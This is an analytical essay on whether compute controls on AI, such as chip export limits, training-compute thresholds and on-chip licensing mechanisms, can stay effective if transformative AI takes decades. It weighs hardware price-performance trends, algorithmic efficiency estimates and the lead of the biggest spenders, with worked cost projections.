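# Hardware price-performance and the durability of compute controls if transformative AI takes decades

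## Compute controls and the falling price of computation

Compute controls are rules that restrict, license or monitor access to the computing power behind artificial intelligence. This power is called "compute", a term that covers both the chips and the work they do. The best-known control dates from October 2022, when the United States stopped the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. Later proposals go much further, up to treaties that would put nearly every large AI chip in the world under inspection. All of these controls depend on advanced AI systems needing thousands of expensive chips to build.

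The price-performance of chips, meaning the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys after inflation, has risen for decades. This may not be much of a problem for a compute control that has to last five years, but it could be a serious one for a control that has to last thirty. Controls would have to last about that long if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) is still decades away.

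### What an AI chip does

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and both training it and running it consist mostly of multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is called an operation. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of operations at the same time. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, while the compute used to train a model is the total number of operations. The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares that total to the distance a car has travelled.

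The H100, a data-centre chip that the American designer Nvidia announced in 2022, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a chip reaches about 30% of its peak in a real training run. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At 30% of peak, that training would take one H100 about 2,100 years, or about 8,500 H100s three months.

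The "16-bit" refers to bit width, the number of binary digits a chip uses to store a number. Sixteen digits can represent 65,536 different values, while eight can represent only 256. Narrower numbers are less precise but need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. AI developers have been moving to narrower numbers, and a rule that counted only operations per second would give the same chip a higher rating as they did so. US export rules account for this by multiplying operations per second by bit width.

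A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. The arithmetic circuits sit idle when memory cannot supply data fast enough, so memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read or write each second) often determines how much of its peak speed is usable. Data-centre chips usually carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and is faster and more expensive than the memory on a gaming card. Memory capacity matters too. A model of 100 billion numbers at 16 bits each fills 200 gigabytes, while a standard H100 has 80. The developer has to split the model over several chips, which must then keep passing intermediate results to one another through links called the interconnect. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

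A cluster of gaming cards can match a data-centre cluster in total operations per second and still be much worse for training. AI chips also don't all have the same bottleneck. According to the essay *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, high-bandwidth memory is not a bottleneck for designs that keep their data in memory on the processor. A regulator who tracks a single specification could therefore miss a whole class of chips.

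### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest case for regulating AI through its hardware. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Officials can count them and check their specifications, whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

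Few firms can make advanced AI chips. In early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. They estimated that data-centre AI chips were under 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

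Compute controls have gaps even before prices fall. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its computers are running, and most large data centres do ordinary work. Controls also mainly affect training. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far less hardware, and someone who steals the model's weights doesn't need a training cluster.

Sastry and colleagues themselves raise a bigger long-term worry. They write that compute controls work best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using that much compute requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, better chips lower the price of each operation, and new training methods may let developers spread one training run over several smaller sites.

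Compute has also been compared to uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that inspectors can measure. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computation that an AI system of a given ability needs, at least not one near today's levels.

### Three kinds of control

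The oldest kind of compute control is a limit on chip sales. A government sets technical thresholds, and exporters need permission to sell chips above them to certain buyers. The American rules of 2022 work this way, and officials have revised them several times since. They made exceptions for consumer chips to avoid restricting gamers. These limits weaken as chips just below the thresholds get cheaper, because buyers can partly make up for each chip's lower performance by buying more of them.

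Some compute controls monitor large training runs rather than restrict who can own chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required American companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had then reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, and other proposals would require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. A fixed threshold becomes harder to maintain as computation gets cheaper, because more developers cross it. Regulators must then either monitor all of them or raise the threshold and stop monitoring models that worried them a few years earlier.

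The last kind is a feature built into the chip, called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Sastry and colleagues sketch several. A chip might communicate at full speed only with a pre-authorised group of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster without permission. Or it might slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renews its digital licence. They treat these ideas as exploratory and warn that hackers could target an off switch built for regulators. Chips already in use would lack these features, so it would take years of new production before most of the world's stock had them.

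### Decades as an assumption

Many forecasters now think transformative AI is years away, not decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Such forecasts are volatile. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the group had given only even odds of the AI researcher arriving before 2029. But the forecasts are reason enough to treat "decades" as a supposition worth exploring rather than the expected outcome.

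Transformative AI could take decades because it proves hard to develop or because governments deliberately delay it. A deliberate delay would not contradict the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They go on to argue for such a slowdown.

If transformative AI takes decades to develop, compute controls will have little to prevent until someone is close to building it, and by then computation will have been getting cheaper for twenty or thirty years. How well the controls work at that point depends on why AI was hard to develop. If it requires far more computation than anyone can afford today, developers will still need giant facilities, which regulators can find. But if the obstacle was a missing idea, thousands of people may already have the hardware to exploit that idea when it is discovered.

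Deliberate delay requires much more of compute controls, because they have to work for the whole period. In AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. One commenter on its announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could, in many cases, provide 15 to 30 years of delay even while algorithms kept improving, but he didn't show how he reached that figure.

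*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The proposed halt could last decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

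Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and they accept that the threshold for monitoring clusters would have to fall at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall below one H100 within three years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, which is why their treaty also restricts AI research.

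Even if the research ban holds, the sixteen chips will still get cheaper. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander (2026) puts the fall in the price of an operation at about 30% a year. If that continued, the computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $14,000 after ten years and $400 after twenty. This simple extrapolation leaves out the memory and interconnect that a cluster needs. Still, enforcing a treaty would be a very different task if it meant finding every $400 purchase rather than every $500,000 cluster.

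A delay also has to start early enough. Scher and colleagues note that once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training, which is much more invasive.

### What it means for a control to bind

People who argue about whether compute controls will still work in 2045 often mean different things by "work", because a control can bind in at least three senses.

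A compute control can keep a fixed AI capability, such as helping an amateur design a pathogen, from people who would misuse it. Each fall in the cost of computation makes the capability easier for them to get. Some capabilities never required much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

A compute control can keep rivals behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest amounts of compute at a given time. This is the usual purpose of an export control. It succeeds if the gap remains, even if rivals gain a great deal in absolute terms.

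Compute controls can instead keep frontier training visible to regulators, so that they know who is training the most capable systems and can step in. This requires frontier training to stay large and rare enough to notice, but it doesn't require denying anyone compute.

If the price of computation falls tenfold and nothing else changes, anyone with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million. This weakens a control meant to keep the model's abilities scarce. Controls meant to keep rivals behind the leading company, or to make its data centre easy to find, are largely unaffected. The leader, still spending $100 million, trains with ten times as much compute as before. Its rivals are as far behind in compute as they were if their budgets have not grown, and its data centre is no harder to find. Sastry and colleagues similarly write that the damage from hardware progress largely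 depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter.

The reason timelines are long affects which of these purposes compute controls need to serve. An agreement to postpone superintelligence has to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach, and staying ahead of rivals does not achieve that. Scher and colleagues therefore stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock. If AI is simply hard to develop, weaker controls may be enough. Regulators who can see the frontier get some warning of what cheaper systems will be able to do a few years later, and Sastry and colleagues suggest using that time to build defences, with the help of the powerful computers that governments can still control.

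### Four views and the facts between them

The most pessimistic view is that controls will fail as computation gets cheaper, because work that now requires a guarded data centre will eventually run on equipment that nobody tracks. Others reply that the biggest spenders will stay ahead and remain governable, because cheaper computation helps them too and the most dangerous systems will appear in their facilities first. A more interventionist view is that governments can keep computation scarce by slowing progress in chips. Some expect controls to last because officials can adjust thresholds and add safeguards as the hardware changes.

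These views overlap, and someone could hold the first about a fixed capability and the second about the frontier. Where they conflict, much of the disagreement is about facts. The pessimists' case requires the price of computation to keep falling for decades, which depends partly on how much more efficient physics allows chips to become. It also requires consumer hardware or second-hand data-centre chips to be usable for serious training despite slow links and small memories. Electricity matters to both sides, since even a cheap chip needs power that somebody must pay for and a utility can meter. Those who trust in renewal must account for the record of the United States, which has been adjusting computer export thresholds since the 1990s, sometimes well behind the market. They must also show that safeguards built into new chips can spread through the world's stock before there are enough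 unprotected chips to do the damage.

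## The view that cheap computation will undo the controls

Many people who expect cheap computation to undo compute controls still want governments to adopt them as a temporary measure. They reason that any dangerous AI capability takes a finite amount of compute to create, and that the price of that compute keeps falling. A control works only while few people can afford that much compute. Once millions can, officials would have to monitor households as well as companies. On this view, every control on a particular capability will eventually stop working, though nobody knows when.

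*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes this case at length. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty with the sixteen-chip limit. He writes that compute-based governance "would likely become infeasible" if, for example, a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He considers a failure of chip monitoring reversible, but continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse.

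Other supporters of compute governance share this worry. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that the strategy could become ineffective if algorithms keep improving at their current pace. However, this argument applies only to fixed levels of capability, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that governing the frontier as it advances will probably be enough.

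### A "five- or 10-year era"

*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is a three-hour interview in which Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pressed Heim on how long compute controls could last. Heim researched compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the following year he was a lead author on Sastry and colleagues' case for hardware regulation. He guessed that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were then using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

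Wiblin asked when an individual could train a model like GPT-4 for about $100,000. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, although Heim thought that this covered the whole development and that the final training run might have cost less than half of it. Heim assumed that the compute needed halves every year because of better algorithms, and that the price of compute halves every two years because of better hardware. Together, these would halve the training cost three times every two years, so it would fall a thousandfold in a little under seven years. Heim's own rough answer was seven to eight years.

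He added that it probably wouldn't happen that fast. His figure for algorithms came from image recognition and might not apply to language models. New ideas might get harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Memory was also growing more slowly than processing speed, so a home user might have a fast enough processor but too little memory to hold the model.

Wiblin replied that obstacles like these would cause little delay because progress is exponential. Making the task four times harder would add only another year or two. He was confident it would take no more than 15 years and thought it could take 10. He also considered a budget of $100,000 a strict test, since many more people can find $1 million or $10 million, and anyone short of chips can train for longer. "We're talking about a five- or 10-year era here," he concluded. After that, governments would have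 to deny people hardware much more forcefully, centralise it under constant monitoring, or accept that everyone has the technology.

Heim hoped for a few more years than that, but he agreed that his field could not be expected to prevent access forever. Both men expected defence to replace denial of access, with governments and large companies using their stronger models to protect everyone from weaker ones. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would patrol the internet and shut down attacks faster than any person could follow. He found this terrifying because people would have to let machines use force without asking first. Heim thought defence might stay more manual.

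### The price of a $100 million training run

Heim's estimate combined progress in hardware and algorithms. Hardware alone improves more slowly, and how far the cost of a run falls depends heavily on the growth rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown by roughly 30–50% a year, depending on the number format. The first two rows of the table below roughly span that range, and the last represents a marked slowdown. In every row, the algorithm stays the same and the cost of the run falls in proportion to the price of computation.

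| Yearly growth in price-performance | Cost today | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | $100 million | $1.9 million | $34,000 | $640 |
| 30% | $100 million | $7.3 million | $530,000 | $38,000 |
| 15% | $100 million | $25 million | $6.1 million | $1.5 million |

(Growth of 30% in price-performance isn't the same as a 30% fall in price. It cuts the price by 23% a year, while a 30% yearly fall corresponds to growth of 43%.)

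After 20 years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 180. At 49% growth, the run would cost about as much as a car. At 15%, thousands of companies and universities could afford it, but the purchase would still be large enough for a regulator to notice. The table leaves out staff and failed experiments, which don't get cheaper as chips do, and it assumes that memory and interconnect keep up.

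### Better algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. While that rate lasts, it far outpaces hardware improvement. Four and a half years of it would cut the cost of a training run as much as 20 years of 49% annual growth in hardware price-performance, and less than three years would match 20 years at 30%. One H100 would have needed 2,100 years to train GPT-4. After a little over four years of such algorithmic progress, it could train an equally capable model in one year, if its memory allowed.

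To get their figure, Ho and colleagues first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much a model gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

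The weak point is *k*, which measures how much extra compute improves a model. The lower it is, the more of the progress must come from better algorithms. The first two Llama families give yearly algorithmic gains of five and four times, but Llama 3.1 gives twenty, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They estimate that hardware price-performance doubled every two years, while the compute needed for the task halved every nine months. Over four years, those rates multiply to a 160-fold gain, 4-fold from hardware and 40-fold from reduced compute needs, which is close to the 200-fold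 fall in cost. Heim and Pilz use the term "access effect" for the way more people can reach a fixed level of AI performance as it gets cheaper.

According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. They would have fallen below the general threshold in President Biden's executive order if it had remained in force. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's very largest models used more.

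### Britain's ban on textile machinery

During the first industrial revolution, Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and the know-how behind it, a policy it abandoned in the mid-nineteenth century. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the policy as "wholly unsuccessful" in keeping the technology from rival industries in the United States and continental Europe. They treat the case as typical of export controls, which make a technology harder and more expensive to get for a while but rarely stop it from spreading. They expect the same of controls on AI chips, partly because restrictions give the excluded countries a strong reason to develop their own.

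The comparison with Britain's ban fits a government trying to hold back foreign industries better than one trying to keep a dangerous capability from amateurs, who will never build their own chips and are waiting for the price to fall. Chips may also be harder to copy than looms. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would shrink to 2.2% in 2027. Britain's ban eventually failed, but that doesn't show how many years it delayed the country's rivals, which someone hoping to gain time would want to know.

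### Is the dangerous amount fixed?

How much compute a developer needs depends on what they start with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also saves a great deal of compute. An amateur therefore needn't repeat the $100 million run, and controls could fail much sooner than the table suggests.

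Compute controls could even fail overnight if someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so the price of training another would no longer matter much.

However, a capability that is dangerous today may be harmless later. Heim suggested that by the time everyone can train a given model, defenders with better models may have little to fear from it. If so, the amount of compute that regulators need to worry about rises over time, and the falling price of training older models is less of a concern.

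### Will the rates last?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2–6 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16–60, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This comes close to measuring how quickly followers can reproduce what a leader has already done, which is what matters for this argument. But a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any successor would look efficient by comparison. If the objection is right, the compute needed to match an inefficient model drops steeply at first and then more slowly.

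Small developers may also gain less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88% of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. If many techniques behave like this, progress measured on giant clusters overstates the gains for someone with a few chips. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption.

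Controls might even slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in investment would slow that progress too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, however, suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

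Sixfold annual gains can't continue for decades. After 20 years, training GPT-4 would take about five billion operations, which an H100 could finish in some 20 microseconds. Algorithms are also unlikely to improve that much without producing transformative AI. If such AI is still decades away because it is hard to build, algorithmic progress has probably slowed, or it no longer helps with whatever is missing. If governments are deliberately delaying it, they must be restricting research as well, which Barnett thinks is necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. The hardware table is therefore probably a better long-run guide than the sixfold rate. But a few more years of rapid algorithmic progress could still bring today's models within reach of individuals.

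### What the time is for

A control can be useful even if it eventually expires. Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between a leading company's discovery of a dangerous capability and the moment when many others can reproduce it. They want companies to warn governments as soon as the period begins, so that both can study the threat and build defences. Limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute lengthens this period. The approach could work well for software, because a company with a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

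Heim and Pilz warn, however, that biology may greatly favour attackers, so that even a much better model would not provide an adequate defence. For capabilities like that, they want governments to be ready to restrict access to compute early and delay the spread substantially. But if no defence is ever developed, the delay only postpones the harm.

Governments also may not see the deadline coming. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and keep chip production concentrated now, while both are still fairly easy. An agreement to postpone superintelligence would need this preparation most, since weaker AI might offer no defence against superintelligence. Someone would have to work out how to build superintelligence safely before cheap hardware ended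 the agreement.

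## The view that the biggest spenders stay ahead and stay governable

Cheaper computation also helps the companies that already spend the most on it, so by the time a small group reproduces a leading developer's old model, the developer has a new one. People who stress this expect the newest and most dangerous capabilities to appear first in a few very expensive facilities, where governments can find them, though they don't expect controls to keep old capabilities scarce.

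Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) turned this idea into a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapting earlier work by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on what happens when AI needs less data. Heim and Pilz later summarised the model for a wider audience.

### From dollars to performance

A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware price-performance, written *f*ₕ, converts the money into a budget of *b* operations, and algorithms, written *f*ₐ, convert the operations into performance *p*:

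*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Performance here means a measurable result, such as accuracy on a test. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding security flaws in software. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a capability once its performance crosses some level. They say both functions improve over time but don't claim to know the shape of either.

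On a graph of performance against investment, the combined function is a rising curve, and better chips or algorithms move the whole curve up. A fixed investment then buys more performance, which is the performance effect. Moving a rising curve up also moves it left, so a fixed level of performance costs less, which is the access effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so neither can happen without the other.

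### One capability, three developers

Pilz and colleagues describe how efficiency improvements spread a "Capability X" that is initially out of reach for three kinds of developer. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company adding AI to its products, spends a good deal but doesn't try to lead. The third is an individual or a small research group. The first improvement lets the large investor reach Capability X, the second lets the company reach it, and the third lets the individual reach it. In Heim and Pilz's version, the large investor already has a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the company gets X.

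The model doesn't specify how long these steps take, but they are easy to work out if budgets stay constant. A follower has to wait until efficiency has risen by the same factor as the leader outspends it:

wait in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(*g*),

where *g* is the factor by which a dollar's worth of training improves each year. Suppose the three budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. If hardware price-performance grows by 40% a year and algorithms improve sixfold, *g* is 8.4. The company then gets the capability about two years after the leader, and the individual a little over four years after. If algorithms stand still and hardware improves by 30% a year, the waits are about 18 and 35 years.

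The time followers take to catch up depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the rate of progress, so it doesn't shrink as computation gets cheaper. Slower progress makes the wait longer, so on long timelines, where AI advances slowly, followers also catch up slowly.

### Why rising spending widens the lead

The leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and forecasts $1–10 billion for the next generation. Each time the leader doubles its budget and a follower doesn't, the follower's wait grows by about four months if *g* is 8.4, or by more than two and a half years if *g* is 1.3.

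Leaders have other advantages that the basic model leaves out. They hire many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries secret, and some design their own chips. Their size may also help them get more out of published ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a decade of better algorithms may have made very small training runs only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in hardware. For frontier developers, the gain from algorithms was in the thousands or more. The largest companies can also use the methods that let people without a giant data centre spread a training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore expects the largest cloud companies to keep leading.

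*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for these patterns in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute and how much from better techniques. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. As the model predicts, the leaders pulled ahead by spending more on compute, while older capabilities came to require much less of it.

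Spending and performance are only loosely linked, however. Even after allowing for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some frontier Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs could miss a smaller one that produced an equally capable model. Watching the companies that spend the most overall would be safer, since Anthropic is one of them whatever the size of a particular run.

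### What governments would do with the lead

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Governments could require these companies to test new models for dangerous capabilities, and could monitor large deployments and step in when a model causes harm. Compute also limits how many copies of a trained model a developer can run. Cloud companies could cut off dangerous users. They have dropped customers before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

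The other part of their advice is to use the critical period before a capability spreads to make it less harmful. Some of this work has little to do with AI. For example, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment before many people have a model that can help design a pathogen. Leaders who use their models for defence also have an advantage, because a company with far more chips can run many more copies, even if a rival's model is nearly as good.

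None of this works unless governments know what models the leading developers have. The report in 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the best model the company had released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This is close to what Pilz and colleagues want, but a government would need the same from every leading developer, including reluctant ones.

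### Ceilings on performance

A leader's advantage shrinks if further improvement to its models becomes impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost nothing. But the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues treat such ceilings as a feature of particular applications.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. These models learn by predicting text, and their average prediction error, called loss, falls with training compute *C* roughly as

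loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can bring loss below 1.7, and each further reduction towards it takes more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that by 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. With their main figures, the gap in loss between the two grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are well ahead a "governance window", during which rules can target a few organisations.

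A tiny difference in loss may still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three of the earlier authors, shows that whether the leader's advantage lasts depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit, such as the share of test questions answered correctly, the leader and a fixed-budget follower always converge in the long run. If it has no limit, the gap can last forever, and under mild conditions it does when the measure grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow growth.

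A cheap smartphone can beat the human world champion at chess, so a more expensive chess computer has no real advantage against people, though it may still have one against the smartphone. Some dangerous capabilities are like playing against people. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model adds little to the danger. Others, such as attacking computer networks whose defenders keep adapting, are more like a match between two chess computers. The leader's advantage lasts longer in these contests, and defensive AI is most useful in them.

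### Leaks, theft and attackers' advantages

The basic model assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. But when a company publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, others don't have to wait until they can train a comparable one, however large the company's budget. A company can refuse users or withdraw the service if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. Open models already tend to follow the best closed ones within about a year, according to studies that Fogelson and colleagues cite.

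Theft has much the same effect, except that the thief may keep the model secret. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Concentrating the most dangerous models in a few companies makes them easier to oversee but also easier for spies to find. Oversight of the biggest spenders therefore has to include their security.

A lead is also less useful where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Models that their developers cannot control pose a similar problem. A careful leader might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, but building another would keep getting cheaper until someone less careful could afford it. For these cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict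 development, including moratoria on certain areas of research.

### When spending can no longer outgrow the economy

Pilz and colleagues accept that large investors can sustain exponential spending growth only for a limited time. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their expected total for 2026 above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. If that total kept tripling every two years, it would pass the world's present output, roughly $120 trillion, in about nine years.

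Only part of this money pays for training, so training budgets could grow for somewhat longer by taking a larger share, but not for decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that AI spending is already reducing the cash flow of the largest technology companies, and that investors' fears about it contributed to the fall in share prices.

If leaders' and followers' budgets eventually grow only as fast as the economy, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the followers' wait. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, which rises with the logarithm of compute, a constant ratio gives a constant gap in capability. On measures that rise more slowly than the logarithm, the gap would shrink. Gundlach and colleagues also tried stopping the growth in investment after five years, and it made little difference to the gap in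 loss, because diminishing returns had already removed most of the benefit of extra spending.

The frontier itself would advance more slowly if spending stopped growing. In their main figures, the leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year: 3.6-fold from spending, 1.4-fold from hardware and 2.8-fold from algorithms. Hardware and algorithms alone would give less than 4-fold growth a year, about half the pace on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms might also improve more slowly if their gains depend on scale. Regulators would then face new dangerous capabilities less often and have longer to prepare for each.

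The reason growth stops matters more. If leaders run short of capital or electricity while bigger models are still profitable, they have a strong incentive to keep their lead. But if bigger models stop earning back their cost, the leaders may cut spending while others continue to catch up. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap in compute could then shrink. If the ratio of budgets fell tenfold, a follower's wait would shorten by about a year at today's rapid rates of progress, and by nearly nine years if only hardware improved, at 30% a year. More companies would also be close to the frontier, so regulators might have to watch fifty developers instead of five.

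### Hard problems and deliberate delay

This view is strongest if transformative AI is decades away because of a lack of compute rather than a missing idea. The biggest spenders would then probably reach it first, and everyone else would have to wait a long time because progress would be slow.

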